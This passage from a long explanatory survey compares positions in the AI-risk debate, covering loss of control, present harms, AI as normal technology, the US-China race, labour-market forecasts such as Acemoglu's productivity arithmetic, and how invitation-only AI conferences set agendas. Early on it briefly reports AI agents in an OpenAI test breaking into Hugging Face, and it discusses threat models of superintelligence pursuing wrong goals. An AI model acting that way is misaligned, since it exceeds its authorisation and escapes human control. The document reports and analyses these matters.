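LeCun's proposed remedy raises another problem, because a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal is more goal-directed than a text predictor, and goal-directedness is what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears most. The institute's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, with lethal results. A guardrail stops a harmful plan only if its designers thought to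 forbid the harm and the world model predicts it correctly. LeCun's confidence depends on engineers getting both right for systems that may understand the world better than they do.

The comparison with aircraft also supports the case for outside oversight. Flying is safe because regulators certify aircraft, investigators study crashes and airlines must act on the findings. LeCun himself says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Even if the recent accidents were "totally preventable", as he says, similar ones can happen again if nobody makes the companies prevent them. Bengio draws the opposite conclusion to LeCun's from similar events. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he names autonomous agents as the central threat and asks for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

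### Present harms and the language of digital minds

Bessent and LeCun both traced the break-in to people at OpenAI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had argued in 2023 that responsibility always lies with the people who build AI systems. A 2021 paper they co-wrote, known as "Stochastic Parrots", likened language models to parrots that combine words by probability without understanding them. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited the paper, and three days after the letter appeared, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected the letter's account of the danger.

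Their main objection was to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that calling a program a mind leads people to believe that a sentient being produced its output. People then trust the output too readily and treat the program as the one acting, when a company chose its training data, released it and profited from it. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Ordinary reporting can easily make the same shift. "The agents broke into Hugging Face" describes the same event as "OpenAI ran a test that led to a break-in at Hugging Face", but it leaves out the company that ran the test.

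Gebru and colleagues complain that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale to build products, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argue that the people who should have a say include workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and immigrants who face automated border surveillance. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

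Critics who focus on present harms want companies to have to say when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation founded in 2017 that studies the power of technology companies, goes further. Its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* says that companies should have to demonstrate that they are not doing harm, instead of leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* criticises the use of promises about AGI to end arguments. Complaints about a data centre's water use or a warehouse worker's hours can seem petty if a machine that will cure diseases and fix the climate is about to arrive.

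Some researchers want their colleagues to stop using AGI as a target. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that scholars dispute the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Gebru and colleagues had likewise denied that the race to build larger systems was a "preordained path". They described it as a set of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulation can change.

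The claim that talk of digital minds moves responsibility from companies to machines is about how audiences react, and the statement offers no experiment or survey to support it. The reaction to Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence against a strong version of the claim, since a senior official blamed the management after weeks of headlines about rogue agents. The pause letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI, even though it talked of minds. A person can believe that a machine might act against its makers' wishes and still hold them responsible for building it, as the law can hold an owner responsible for a dangerous dog.

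Liability also works less well for the harms that worry Chan and colleagues. It deters companies by making them pay afterwards, and nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or the people who would sue. Gebru and colleagues would reply that such a catastrophe is imaginary. In 2023 they also listed "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, and in mathematics it is now real. But their case about workers, artists and data doesn't depend on that judgement. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can still have been trained on stolen work, and greater capability would probably concentrate power further.

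Marcus's position is between Gebru's and LeCun's. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. LeCun worries about the talk itself, and says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that fears of extinction are making some high-school students depressed.

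### Normal technology: why institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have very large effects, but they class it as a normal technology, along with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, rather than a separate species with its own plans, and that its effects will arrive as gradually as those of earlier inventions.

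Change is gradual because many steps separate a laboratory result from a changed society. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained the staff. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an outside study found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Such failures give doctors and regulators good reason to want evidence before they rely on the next tool.

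In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view for a time of much more capable systems. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether the person takes seriously the bottlenecks between capability and effect. They argue that AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years accept the power but overlook the bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe, do the same. Other people defend existing professions and procedures as if they were fixed, and would keep self-driving cars off the road even though, according to the paper, the cars are safer than human drivers. The three want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and they founded a research organisation, STABL,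 to do so.

Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. An optimist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, but think work should start there. They ask whether computer simulation could replace part of a trial, and whether regulators could approve drugs by a better process without making patients less safe. They see institutions as limiting the speed of change and providing stability while it happens, but also as needing serious reform.

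They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to build tests for it, but they doubt the evidence that it is close. Most tests use tasks with answers that a computer can verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those and on open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents wrote their own research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the trials as models improve, so a result from one generation of agents shouldn't be relied on for long.

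METR's finding at Anthropic fits this view better than it might seem, because the speed-up was on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors accept that progress is fast. The two groups would disagree if open-ended research also sped up, or if well-specified tasks turned out to be enough for the feedback loop. LeCun makes nearly the same distinction when he treats mathematics and software as exceptions. Much of the remaining doubt among critics of very different temperaments is now about whether success at checkable tasks carries over to work that nobody can quickly check.

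They propose a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) is only one part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it would be unwise to rely on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. The defence they consider most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. Resilience would still be useful if the feedback loop never started, or if it started in a country whose government had ignored all advice.

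The argument that institutions slow the adoption of AI is weakest inside an AI company. A hospital needs years to adopt a new system, but a company that builds a better research model can use it almost at once to develop the next one, with no regulator to satisfy and few habits to change. Downstream bottlenecks could slow AI's effects on medicine, law or manufacturing but barely slow this research loop. Institutions don't much restrain attackers either. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to reform its procurement. The emphasis on resilience helps against such attacks, but only the tests of automated research address the loop, and they can warn of a problem without preventing it.

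Another objection is that electricity and the internet are poor comparisons for AI. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than either. Engineers can calculate what a circuit will do, but the people who train an AI model have to test it to find out what it can do, and may miss something. Narayanan has said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People will dispute whether today's agents meet that description, because "fairly general-purpose" is vague.

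### The race between states and the cost of going slowly

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the greatest risk from AI is that China will achieve global dominance in it and the United States and its allies will not. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he writes that China's rulers see AI as a means of controlling their population and intend to spread that model abroad. He wants companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they can, and governments to work with them to secure a Western lead. He dismisses the fear that AI will kill everybody as a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control.

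David Sacks, a technology investor, brought a similar view into government as Trump's adviser on AI. In July 2025 he signed *America's AI Action Plan* with the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It proposes to cut regulation, build data centres faster and export American AI to allies. It also addresses safety by supporting research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

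Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shares the aim of American leadership but thinks American policy endangers it. He has argued that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China push Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that the United States would be better off if the whole world built on its technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since it would sell many more chips. The action plan, by contrast, calls for stricter enforcement of export controls. People who agree that China is the danger can therefore recommend opposite policies, depending on whether they think export controls slow China down or help it become independent of American chips.

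If a modest lead in AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, holding back alone would be reckless. Chan and colleagues take that possibility seriously, and Vinge made much the same point in 1993 about laws against superhuman machines. A lead could even help with safety, since a country that is well ahead can afford to pause and run more tests. But the case for racing depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Andreessen can recommend speed because he already regards AI as a tool. If he is wrong about control, the leading country will only be the first to face the problem.

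Some also doubt that China is running the same race. Jordan finds the Chinese "more measured" and focused on making systems work for a huge society with huge problems. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds that the leaders of American frontier AI companies have published a series of essays on the future and dangers of AI, while their Chinese counterparts have not and their companies get on with releasing products. The absence of essays is weak evidence about intentions, though, because executives in China may have reasons not to publish their fears or ambitions.

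The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a deeper objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that states overtake each other by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, more than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, yet the United States rose furthest, largely because it had many engineers who could apply new machinery across its industries. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on diffusion to Ding's book. On this view, a government that wanted to beat China would put less effort into building the next model first and more into helping schools, hospitals and small manufacturers use existing models well. The argument would fail if an intelligence explosion gave the leader an advantage too sudden for diffusion to matter, so it depends on the same disputed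 question about automated research.

Andreessen also makes an argument that does not depend on a rival state. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and compares this to murder. On this view the danger is delay, and regulators and the people who alarm them are responsible for it. The moral point has some force, since a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives has lost as much as someone killed in an accident. The number of such patients depends on what is holding up the cure. If it is clinical trials, delaying the next AI model by a year might cause few deaths, while shortening the trials by a year could save many lives.

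### What the positions disagree about

Some of these disputes are about facts, and the best attempt to isolate them came from people on opposite sides. They had written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and then transforms the world, and *AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups met to look for points they could all endorse, and *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results.

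Both sides expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, but thought it might keep failing at mundane tasks for the rest of the decade. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived soon. Much of their disagreement over the word "normal" was therefore about when strong AGI would arrive. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so their joint statement opposes giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. It supports transparency, independent audits and governments that can track the industry, and it warns against an unmonitored feedback loop of AI improving AI.

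They still disagreed about what would happen. According to the joint statement, *AI 2027* predicted a radical transformation within a decade, perhaps including superintelligence, with a sharp acceleration once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that people who expect imminent superintelligence combine, in each claim, a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Critics who attack the speed often sound as if they deny the direction, and the successes of 2026 have made that damaging to their case.

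Evidence could in principle settle several of these disputes: whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research, whether containment can work on more capable agents, whether export controls slow China down, and whether talk of digital minds makes people less inclined to blame companies. But the answers may come too late to be useful, and they would not resolve every disagreement.

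Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about how to weigh harm to workers that is certain today against a small chance of extinction. They could also disagree about whether a government powerful enough to stop dangerous research is itself too dangerous, which matters for LeCun's defence of open models as well as for treaties. Andreessen treats American dominance as good, but a citizen of a third country might not. Gebru and colleagues reject the demand that society "adapt" to what a few companies decide to build, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make adaptation central to their programme. Better measurements wouldn't resolve this dispute, because it is partly about who gets to decide. Agreement on the joint statement was easier because its signatories already shared most of their values.

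The table compares the positions by the problem each one names, its cause, who is responsible and what should be done.

| Position | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI advances faster than people can oversee or stop it | Automated AI research, with competition making it hard to slow down | Companies and rival states; governments must act | Reporting, audits, ways to slow development, treaties |
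| Controllable tool | Badly built systems, and public fear of imaginary ones | Poor engineering and exaggerated claims | Companies that build carelessly or spread alarm | Safety standards, built-in guardrails, open research |
| Present harms | Exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media, concentrated power | Decisions that companies make for profit | Companies that build and deploy AI | Disclosure, liability, a say for the people affected |
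| Normal technology | Society gains too little from AI and is poorly protected against it | Slow organisations, outdated rules, weak defences | Governments, professions and organisations that use AI | Institutional reform, resilience, tests of automated research |
| Race with a rival state | A rival gains military power and sets the rules | The rival's efforts and restraint at home | The rival government and domestic regulators | Faster building and exports; chip controls are disputed |
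| Slowed progress | Cures and other benefits arrive too late | Regulation and public alarm | Regulators and campaigners for a slowdown | Fewer restrictions on development |

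## Jobs and growth: how economic impact is placed beside catastrophic risk

The debate over whether AI will change society gradually or within a few years is partly about jobs and growth, and economists have discussed it at meetings on AI risk since at least January 2015. That month, the Future of Life Institute held a closed conference in Puerto Rico, with one afternoon on the economy and the next on the intelligence explosion. The organisers asked the economists how to reap the "economic bounty" of AI while minimising "unwanted side-effects on the labor market" (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015).

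### From side effects to obsolescence

The 2015 wording treats harm to the labour market as a side effect of something worth having. It implies that AI will make society richer, that there will still be a labour market, and that good policy can limit the damage to it. In that scenario, some workers change jobs or take lower pay, but most people still work.

Ten years later the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A context note lists "human economic obsolescence" first among the concerns. This is a much bigger claim, because it means that employers will no longer want human labour at any wage a person could live on.

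Superintelligent AI would make human workers obsolete only if it were also cheap and plentiful, which the definition of superintelligence doesn't require. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital still employs a typist, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Likewise, machines that were better than people at everything could still leave people some work if there were too few machines to do it all. Pay would then depend on what the machines cost, because no employer has a reason to pay someone more than $2 for an hour of work that a machine can do for $2.

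Some journalists changed the phrase. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists "mass unemployment" among the dangers. Unlike obsolescence, mass unemployment can end when the economy recovers.

The harms listed in the note range from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction", with lost work at the mild end. They are all attributed to superintelligence, and the proposed remedy is not to build it yet. In 2015 the economic problem had a separate session, with its own experts and possible remedies such as apprenticeships and tax reform.

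In July 2026 economists published their own statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. Their four sentences warn of "large-scale job displacement", present "major gains in living standards" as an opportunity, and ask leaders to steer AI so that it complements people, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Displaced workers can find other work, so their wording is closer to that of 2015 than to obsolescence. Agrawal was also a panellist at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Brynjolfsson helped to organise. In his slides there, *AI and Economics* (Brynjolfsson, 2015), Brynjolfsson had already asked whether machine intelligence would complement people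 or substitute for them.

### The economic agenda of 2015

The conference also led to a research agenda and an open letter supporting it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put the economy first among their short-term priorities. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect the wages of different kinds of workers. They also wanted research on markets, such as finance and insurance, that AI could disrupt by predicting human behaviour. They listed education, the minimum wage, taxes and a basic income as policies to study. They suspected that real GDP per person might miss much of the good and harm in a heavily automated economy, and asked for better measures.

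Russell and colleagues discuss people without jobs, but only among their short-term priorities. They mention the aristocrats of antiquity and the citizens of Qatar as people who did not need to work, and ask what allows such populations to flourish. Their long-term priorities, for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, are verifying, securing and controlling it. Researchers who followed this agenda would have studied wages only under modest AI, although the question of obsolescence comes up under superhuman AI. Korinek (2024) later took up that question. He expects AGI to diminish the role of labour while raising productivity enormously, and puts inequality first among eight challenges for economic policy.

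Measurement has improved in some areas. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a dashboard that tracks employment by workers' age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI. This helps with forecasting jobs, the first item on the 2015 list, but it doesn't address the doubts about GDP.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, had already estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Osborne presented the work in Puerto Rico. This is the best-known estimate of job losses, and it came from a programme run by Oxford's Martin School and the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on its subject, at the same institute.

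Frey and Osborne used a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as fully automatable or not. They chose nine variables from the database to represent what machines did badly, which was perceiving and handling objects, being creative, and dealing with people. They then trained a statistical classifier on the nine variables and the 70 labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47% of American workers.

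The result depends on 70 judgements and on the cutoff Frey and Osborne chose. They said it estimated what would be technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many jobs would actually be lost. Others were less careful about this distinction. For example, *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016), an account of an AAAI conference panel with Bostrom and Brynjolfsson, presents the result as a prediction about the next 20 years.

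In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using survey data on what individual workers do. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do something that is hard to automate. Taking this into account, they found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The United States had roughly 20 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than in 2013, but that doesn't refute a claim about which jobs could technically be automated.

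The ranking of occupations is a better test, and it has done poorly in at least one important case. Frey and Osborne gave developers of software applications about a 4% probability of automation because the work is creative. But AI models could write code before robots could clean hotel rooms, and according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, software development is now one of the occupations in which employment of young workers has fallen most visibly.

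### Working through Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, asked how much AI would raise productivity. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. The gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) is the share of tasks that AI affects, $s$, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks, $c$:

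$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx s \times c$$

Each input is itself a product. Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, and another that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those. Multiplying them gives $s = 4.6\%$. In two experiments AI had saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so $c = 14.4\%$. The gain is then 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. (People often quote the saving as 14%, which would give 0.64%.)

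The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% |
| 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

If AI did half of all tasks at the original saving, the gain would be eleven times Acemoglu's, and larger than if AI did his 4.6% of tasks for free. The estimate depends more on the share of tasks than on the saving per task, because the share can rise more than twentyfold, while the saving can rise at most sevenfold before the work is free. The weakest input is the 23% figure, which comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models that now do office work.

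Later estimates assume that AI saves more labour. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used an exposed share of about 40% and labour savings that start at about 25% and grow. It still projected only 1.5% more GDP by 2035, because it assumed that companies would adopt AI slowly. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations with its model that AI cut the time for a typical task by about 80%. It calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if everybody adopted AI within ten years. The company later lowered this to about one point to allow for tasks that the model gets wrong.

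Acemoglu's formula also has limits whatever inputs are used. It is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable when half the economy is involved. It also counts only savings on existing tasks, not gains from new products or faster science. Davidson and colleagues model feedback that the formula omits, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive and the higher output pays for more research.

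### What executives and economists forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He described a possible future where the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. Weeks later Jim Farley of Ford said that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly disagreed with Amodei and expected AI to create many jobs as well as destroy some. All three executives have something to gain. Companies would highly value a product that could replace half of their junior staff, so Amodei's warning is also good advertising, though it invites regulation too.

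Economists expect far less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 people with a strong forecasting record, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including staff at AI companies, expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically project for the medium run.

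The researchers also asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, economists expected growth of only 3.3% and unemployment of 6% in 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The unemployment figure hides much of the change, since statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. Combining the two forecasts gives a rough share of adults with jobs:

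- 2025: $62.6\% \times 0.96 = 60\%$
- 2030: $59\% \times 0.94 = 55\%$
- 2050: $55\% \times 0.94 = 52\%$

By 2050, about one adult in twelve would have left the workforce, while unemployment would never have risen above 6%. Part of that decline would be due to ageing, which would shrink the workforce anyway.

### The employment data so far

The American figures for November 2026 show the same problem with the unemployment rate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes an economist who finds this "awesomely strong", since nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Others were alarmed. A labour force can shrink because people retire, fewer immigrants arrive or people give up looking for work,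 and the monthly total doesn't separate these causes. AI investment added some manufacturing jobs. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points by May 2030 to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

His claim about entry-level office work has better support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data from ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, mainly in occupations where AI does the task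 instead of helping someone do it.

A year earlier the gap was 15%. If it kept widening at that rate, it would be about 36% in May 2030, below Amodei's figure of half, though faster progress in AI could change the rate.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it also appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's payroll data than in national surveys. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in both Britain and the United States, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of ADP's data.

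### Why economists end up on both sides

Korinek and Sam Manning, an economist at GovAI, co-wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion with Chan and others, which lists labour disruption among the dangers. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which gives him a better view of the technology but also ties him to a company that sells it.

Most of his profession expects slower change, and doubt about AI is only part of the reason. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* points out that two economists who both give rapid progress a 20% chance may disagree widely about what it would do to growth and work. They differ over how fast companies will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace old ones, and how regulators will respond. Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AI as a normal technology on the same considerations.

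In the rapid scenario, the economists expected productivity to grow by 2% a year in 2030 instead of 1%. Acemoglu's formula gives an extra point a year for ten years if AI saves 21% on half of all tasks. That is a small saving from machines that surpass people at most things, so the economists must think that companies will be slow to use them or that the remaining human tasks will hold everything else back. Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecast well, but it works less well for 2050, when companies would have had twenty years to adapt and the economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. That figure is defensible only if bottlenecks last for decades, and Korinek's work with Davidson treats such bottlenecks as something that automation can overcome.

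Economists with very different forecasts can sign the same text. Acemoglu supported the July 2026 statement, which says AI "may" become radically more powerful. Three weeks earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) had reported his low opinion of the discussion in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. Acemoglu wanted to redirect AI for the benefit of workers, which doesn't require expecting an explosion.

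### Whether jobs and extinction compete for attention

According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff argue that fear of an AI takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

Others treat economic impact and catastrophic risk as a single concern. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economic power shapes politics and culture, so people who lose their economic role could lose their influence over both, perhaps for good. A permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if political influence depends on economic usefulness. Pensioners in democracies have a great deal of influence without working, although they once worked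 and live among people who still do.

Some American unions and opponents of superintelligence have endorsed the same declaration on AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, started an AI initiative in October 2025, which SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* describes as concerned with surveillance, unjust layoffs and human oversight of employment decisions. In March 2026 the federation's technology institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. So did Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence. Whittaker also endorsed it, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026).

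*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines concerns about jobs and catastrophic risk by describing a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles". It demands a prohibition on superintelligence and says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. It does not contain the word "extinction". The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, got unions to back its prohibition with a text largely about jobs, families and corporate power.

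This is good evidence that each concern can help win organisations' support for the other. It is weaker evidence about attention, because an endorsement takes little effort and nobody has shown that unions or legislators then spent more time on either subject. The following month, Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called the AI race "reckless and dangerous", complaining that it had "no guardrails or protections for people", in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

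Concerns about jobs and catastrophic risk are more likely to compete once governments have to choose remedies. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey preferred retraining support to five other policies. Retraining would do little to help workers if employers no longer needed human labour, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't help a 23-year-old who can't find a first job because of models companies already have.

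## Invitation-only conferences: how guest lists, programmes and voting rules set the agenda

Economists spent a whole afternoon discussing jobs in Puerto Rico in 2015 because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited them and the organisers had set aside the time. Before any argument begins at a conference, somebody has to pay for it, draw up the guest list, word the questions and decide whether reporters may listen. If the guests are to issue a statement, somebody also has to write the first draft and decide how many of them must agree with it.

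The organisers of three AI meetings, held in 2009, 2015 and 2017, published enough about these choices for readers to compare them. Two of the meetings were at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast that biologists made famous in 1975.

### The 1975 meeting on DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects gut bacteria. Other scientists worried about the hazards of such combinations, known as recombinant DNA. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes how scientists responded. In 1973 they asked the US National Academy of Sciences for guidelines. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, which in 1974 called on researchers to stop this work until the hazards were better understood. The researchers stopped. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a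 handful of lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar deciding how to resume the work. They recommended physical barriers and biological ones, such as using organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A year later the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

This agreement had force because the biologists had already stopped work and would have lost their research if they failed to agree, and because many depended on a public funder that could turn advice into rules. Berg himself credited the narrow agenda, which covered only plausible risks that technical experts could reduce.

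Critics object to that same narrowness. Discussing containment did not settle whether people wanted genetically modified food or who should profit from it, and assurances about containment did little to calm the public when the food arrived in the 1990s. In 2000 many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting with ethicists, historians and officials. The meeting concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and scientists now had commercial interests in the answers. Biologists still use the format, though they include more ethicists. In November 2025 a meeting at Asilomar considered the ethics of growing human brain tissue in the laboratory, according to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

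The table sets out how the organisers of the three AI meetings made the same choices.

| | AAAI panel, 2009 | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners and backers | The field's scientific society | FLI, Jaan Tallinn and a Cambridge research centre | FLI, with money from Tallinn, Elon Musk, Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy and an academic centre |
| People | 25 panellists, 19 of them in the photograph of the meeting | 79 in the group photograph | 156 on the published list |
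| Subjects | Long-term concerns; short-term challenges; ethics and law | Economy; human-level AI; intelligence explosion; law and ethics | Economy; human-level AI; superintelligence; law, policy and ethics |
| Confidentiality | Private discussion, then a summary by the chairs | No press; statements shared only with the speaker's permission | Videos and slides published with the speaker's approval |
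| Record of agreement | The chairs' description of the overall view | Signatures on an open letter | At least 90% support for each principle |
| What followed | A long-term study at Stanford | $10 million for research | 23 principles, open to further signatures |

### 2009: experts reassure the public

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panellists listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* were all established researchers, and none was a prominent advocate of the idea of an intelligence explosion, as Vinge and Yudkowsky were. A subgroup called "Pace, Concerns, Control" therefore judged the idea without any of its prominent advocates.

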